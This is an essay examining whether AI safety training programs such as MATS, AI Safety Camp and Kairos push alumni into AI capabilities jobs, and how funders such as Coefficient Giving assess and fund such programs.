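MATS fellows who want an extension write a research plan that names a danger and explains how their project would reduce it. Ryan Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that this plan counts for more than anything except the mentor's feedback. MATS also relies on the plan when employers ask whom to hire, so fellows who want a good reference have a reason to think about why their work matters for safety. But a good reference could also help a fellow get a capabilities job, unless MATS declines to give one.

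MATS has also tried to increase the number of safety jobs. By 2023, three of its alumni had started teams or organizations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. Kidd said MATS looks for people who can soon lead research and mentor others, even if the program would make a bigger difference to someone else. It also gives other programs the names of at least 100 mentors who met its standard but didn't get a place. This probably helps those programs grow, but more mentors also lead to more graduates looking for work, and the number of jobs may not grow as fast.

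Another approach is to train people for jobs that safety organizations struggle to fill. In 2026 Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, and Kairos, which runs SPAR, announced a three-month residency for 15 to 30 people who want to run programs, manage projects or start organizations. They argued that research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract five or fewer. Graduates should find it easier to get a safety job and will have less to offer a pretraining team, though labs hire program managers too. The residency is far smaller than the research fellowships.

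Some organizers are also trying to keep better track of people. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. It could show how people move between programs and jobs, although those who leave for capabilities teams may not keep their entries up to date. MATS has studied its results for years, but Kidd told Haimes that it is "still hard to see the counterfactuals".

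### No pledge, and few refusals

MATS's reply to its critics doesn't mention asking fellows for a pledge about where they will work, or advising them against capabilities jobs. It counts a return to industry as a success if the person does more alignment-relevant work there or gains skills that could later get them an alignment job. By that standard, a few years on a capabilities team could be a success. The fundraising appeals of AI Safety Camp, whose organizers openly object to some lab jobs, don't mention a pledge either.

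A pledge to avoid capabilities work would be hard to enforce. The program would have to define capabilities work, and under most definitions a graduate could keep the pledge by joining a team with "safety" in its name. But a pledge might make people think about whether to do capabilities work before they have a high-paying offer. If the program later asked alumni whether they had kept the pledge, it would also learn how many had gone into capabilities work, which few programs now publish.

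MATS doesn't seem to have a firm rule about dual-use projects. When Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution asked how MATS handles this problem when choosing research and mentors, Kidd gave the answer described earlier, that all safety work is capabilities work, and didn't offer a test for rejecting projects. He called the race between frontier labs "very reckless" but thought slowing it was mainly a job for governments.

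MATS relies more on choosing mentors carefully. Kidd told Haimes about worrying, as MATS grew, that it might steer the field in the wrong direction. For a recent summer program, about 30 expert advisers reviewed 275 mentor applicants. MATS accepted the top 10% outright, rejected roughly the bottom 40%, and chose among the rest based on past ratings and the need for a variety of research topics. This process probably improves the research, but it isn't designed to keep fellows away from frontier labs, and some of the mentors work at those labs.

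### Lightcone closes its offices

Lightcone, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, responded much more drastically. In January 2023 it said it would close its Berkeley office in March. It had opened the office in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. Several research groups were based there, MATS fellows used it, and Kidd found some of the program's early mentors there. About 500 to 600 people used the office in all, and it cost roughly $1.4 million a year to run.

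*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces the messages in which Oliver Habryka and a colleague, Ben, explained the decision. Habryka had thought the office was valuable because the communities around it seemed roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. By 2023 Habryka no longer trusted that view, partly because of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to these communities. Habryka could not justify spending so much on projects that "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

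Several of Habryka's reasons were about capabilities. Habryka guessed that RLHF had greatly increased investment in AI by making it much easier to sell. Much alignment research also looked "very suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research", which Habryka blamed on the credit researchers could gain by presenting their work as both, rather than on anything inherent in the subject. It also seemed to Habryka that learning about the dangers of very general AI made people more eager to build it. If so, teaching people about the risk could speed up AI development even if they believed what they were taught.

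Habryka was also uneasy that people increasingly equated machine-learning skill with alignment skill. The field was adopting the machine-learning community's ideas about who deserves respect, and Habryka thought those ideas and incentives were dangerous. The concern applies to technical training programs because they teach the skills that community values most.

These were Habryka's beliefs and worries, not the results of a study, and many date from October 2022, before ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX. Habryka suspected that some of the gloom was ordinary discomfort at seeing a social circle become more professional. Lightcone also had practical reasons for closing the office. Ben found that running two sites took too much staff time. Ben also thought a four-day workshop, followed by much more support for a few MATS fellows, would have served the fellows better than 2.5 months in the office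 for everyone.

The closure shows that at least one organizer took the criticism seriously enough to give up a large project. It probably did little to slow the growth of training. Lightcone timed it to avoid disrupting MATS mentorships, and MATS has since grown much larger. Habryka also didn't reject all capacity-building.

### AI Safety Camp's objection to lab jobs

Most programs present a job at a frontier lab as an achievement. In its call for summer 2025, MATS mentioned alumni on safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By contrast, Ellen's fundraising appeal, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, lists the camp's known alumni jobs and comments, "We consider positions at OpenAI to be net negative". The organizers are also "seriously concerned" about jobs at the other labs. The list includes one job at OpenAI, one job and two internships at DeepMind, and a contract at Anthropic, but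 doesn't name the teams.

When a prospective donor asked why others weren't more interested in the camp, Ellen volunteered that some alumni had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind, which "would be a reason not to donate to us". Ellen also worried about alumni who convince themselves that large models are easy to make safe and then sell their solution to companies that use it to make dangerous systems look safe.

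AI Safety Camp has acted on these views mainly through its choice of projects. It says it declines any that enable capabilities work. Ellen runs a stream of projects that aim to slow or stop AI development, but in early 2025 the camp had about five times as many other projects, mostly safety research. Ellen's co-organizer at the time, Linda Linsefors, accepted projects with a sensible plan and limited risk of harm, and left participants to decide whether to join. For its twelfth edition, the camp planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously and to help start more projects on slowing AI down. These measures don't prevent a participant from later joining a lab, and the camp hasn't published evidence that its stance changes where participants later work.

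The stance may have cost the camp money. It raised about $45,000 of the $300,000 it sought for its eleventh edition. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, gave $1,000 but was reluctant to give much more, partly because of Ellen's work on stopping AI. Chen thought that, if forced to choose a side, they might well prefer getting very general AI sooner. Ellen also believed that publicly criticizing Open Philanthropy for supporting the labs had not helped the camp's chances of getting its funding. But Chen had other reasons to hesitate, having seen a claim that the camp's quality was falling and knowing that Linsefors was taking a break from organizing.

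### The largest funder's case

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmaking capacity, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and 80,000 Hours. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal argues that the work deserves far more people, because someone who brings an equally talented friend into the field for life can nearly double their own impact. By the same reasoning, though, that impact also includes the harm done if the friend ends up improving models for a lab.

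Bergal's main evidence that programs can change careers is a survey from 2023. Her team asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. The table shows some of their answers.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | People |
|---|---|---|
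| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX | 2% | 7 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

The survey provides much more evidence about student groups and careers advice than about technical training, partly because it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. Bergal warns against treating the results as current. The team also found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity-building. Respondents may have been more likely to think of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data.

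For the capabilities debate, the choice of respondents is a bigger problem. The team surveyed people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work it considered impactful on catastrophic risks. Some worked at AI labs, but the survey wasn't meant to follow everyone a program had influenced. Someone who attended a student group, learned machine learning and then joined a product team would probably not have been included. Even if all 329 answers were accurate, they couldn't show how many people the same programs had sent into capabilities work.

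In an appendix, Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to the public, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, or empowering "individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse". The last category could include graduates who join capabilities teams, but Bergal doesn't mention them. Bergal cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of a serious negative. Bergal's best guess is that the benefits have substantially outweighed the harms, and that most projects run by thoughtful people who know the field well will do a lot of good. Bergal leaves most of the contrary arguments for private conversation, and encourages skeptics to consider each kind of program separately.

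The comment reply mentioned earlier, apparently also by Bergal, addresses acceleration more directly. Its writer expects little acceleration from now on because so many people already work on AI for other reasons. For most programs, the writer expects the number of people added to work on catastrophic risks to look "extremely favorable" compared with any meaningful acceleration. This is plausible for an average graduate, but the reply includes no estimate of how many graduates go into capabilities or how much each contributes.

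### Evaluations that only the funder has read

Coefficient Giving may have better evidence than it has published. In the discussion of Laura Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that the foundation had carried out "several highly detailed internal investigations" of MATS's impact and never published them. Kidd expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.

Kidd thought such an investigation might even be better than one by an outside evaluator. The main benefit of safety work is a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, and simpler measures, such as counts of papers and jobs, can mislead. An evaluator still has to judge whether the research was useful, and experts disagree even about RLHF. Kidd believed Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who can make these judgments.

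Other commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that choosing the best available grant is a different task from measuring what a program has achieved. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, relies on specialists to measure the effects of the treatments it funds. Another doubted that AI safety experts are necessarily good at evaluation, since few have trained in it. This commenter also argued that the foundation can write down its criteria before it starts, however complicated its idea of a good outcome is. A third wanted Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough calculations for grants of $10 million or more.

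Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, and would like to fund one if that weren't a conflict of interest. By the end, the disagreement was mostly about whether such a team could be found and how useful a private evaluation is in the meantime. A private evaluation may be very useful for deciding on the next grant, but it can't settle the dispute with critics, who don't know whether the foundation counted capabilities hires, how it classified jobs at labs, or what it assumed people would have done otherwise.

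The foundation's judgment of MATS may also be less independent than it appears. Kidd told Haimes that MATS tried from early on to work out how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions and to copy the process. It set up a mentor selection committee that included the experts the foundation consulted, or would have consulted. MATS also asks the committee which organizations are the best places for alumni to work. If the foundation still consults the same people, MATS and its main funder could share blind spots, including about the labs.

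### Other funders and the conditions on their grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, has backed both MATS and AI Safety Camp. At least one of the fund's recommenders, Labenz, knew about the criticism and supported MATS anyway, both in that role and as a small personal donor. He had heard a lot of praise for MATS as a source of safety researchers. He told Kidd in an interview that the dual-use problem was probably the fiercest criticism of safety research, but he believed the field could do better than withdrawing from the research. MATS also sponsors Labenz's podcast, though he said the interview wasn't part of that deal.

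For AI Safety Camp's tenth edition, the fund gave $30,000 through its smaller, faster grant process but no main grant. According to Ellen, the fund said that one person believed strongly in the project, but that about 100 projects were competing for money and funding had become tighter. None of this feedback concerned where alumni work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, gave the camp $85,000 in 2021 and has paid for several projects that began there, but Ellen doesn't report its views on lab jobs.

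Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes guides to charities working on AI risk, has praised AI Safety Camp as cheap and effective for its size. The camp quotes his endorsement in its appeals: "If I was going to back [a talent funnel], I'd start here." The conditional wording leaves open whether he would back any such program.

Programs can still raise large sums without a public count of where their alumni go. Thomas-Walters reports that Kairos raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. Even if Kairos had checked all 80 and found eight in capabilities work, the true share among similar participants could plausibly be from 4% to 19%. Bergal is more confident in Kairos and sees "massive amounts of evidence" for mentorship, student groups and workshops, the three things Kairos supports. But some of that evidence is the testimonials in Bergal's essay,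 which come from people who stayed in the field.

Future donors may have less reason to object to lab jobs. A commenter on Bergal's essay expects AI safety to receive much more money soon from people who became rich through Anthropic. These donors may understand the risks well, but those who still own shares in the company would benefit financially when it hires good graduates of the training programs.

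Neither Bergal's essay nor the camp's account of its grants mentions any condition on where alumni may work. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations to the camp's twelfth edition, the camp listed the terms as a deadline, a cap, a receipt and permission to contact the donor. Funders do sometimes influence programs. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving used to discuss with MATS which kinds of research to support but now trusts MATS's choices, and that some other funders have been more selective.

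Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how the career programs it funds monitor their results. Those standards would be an obvious place to require programs to report how many alumni take capabilities jobs. That requirement would be much easier to meet than a ban on such jobs, which would be difficult to enforce and would give funders a lot of power over people's careers.
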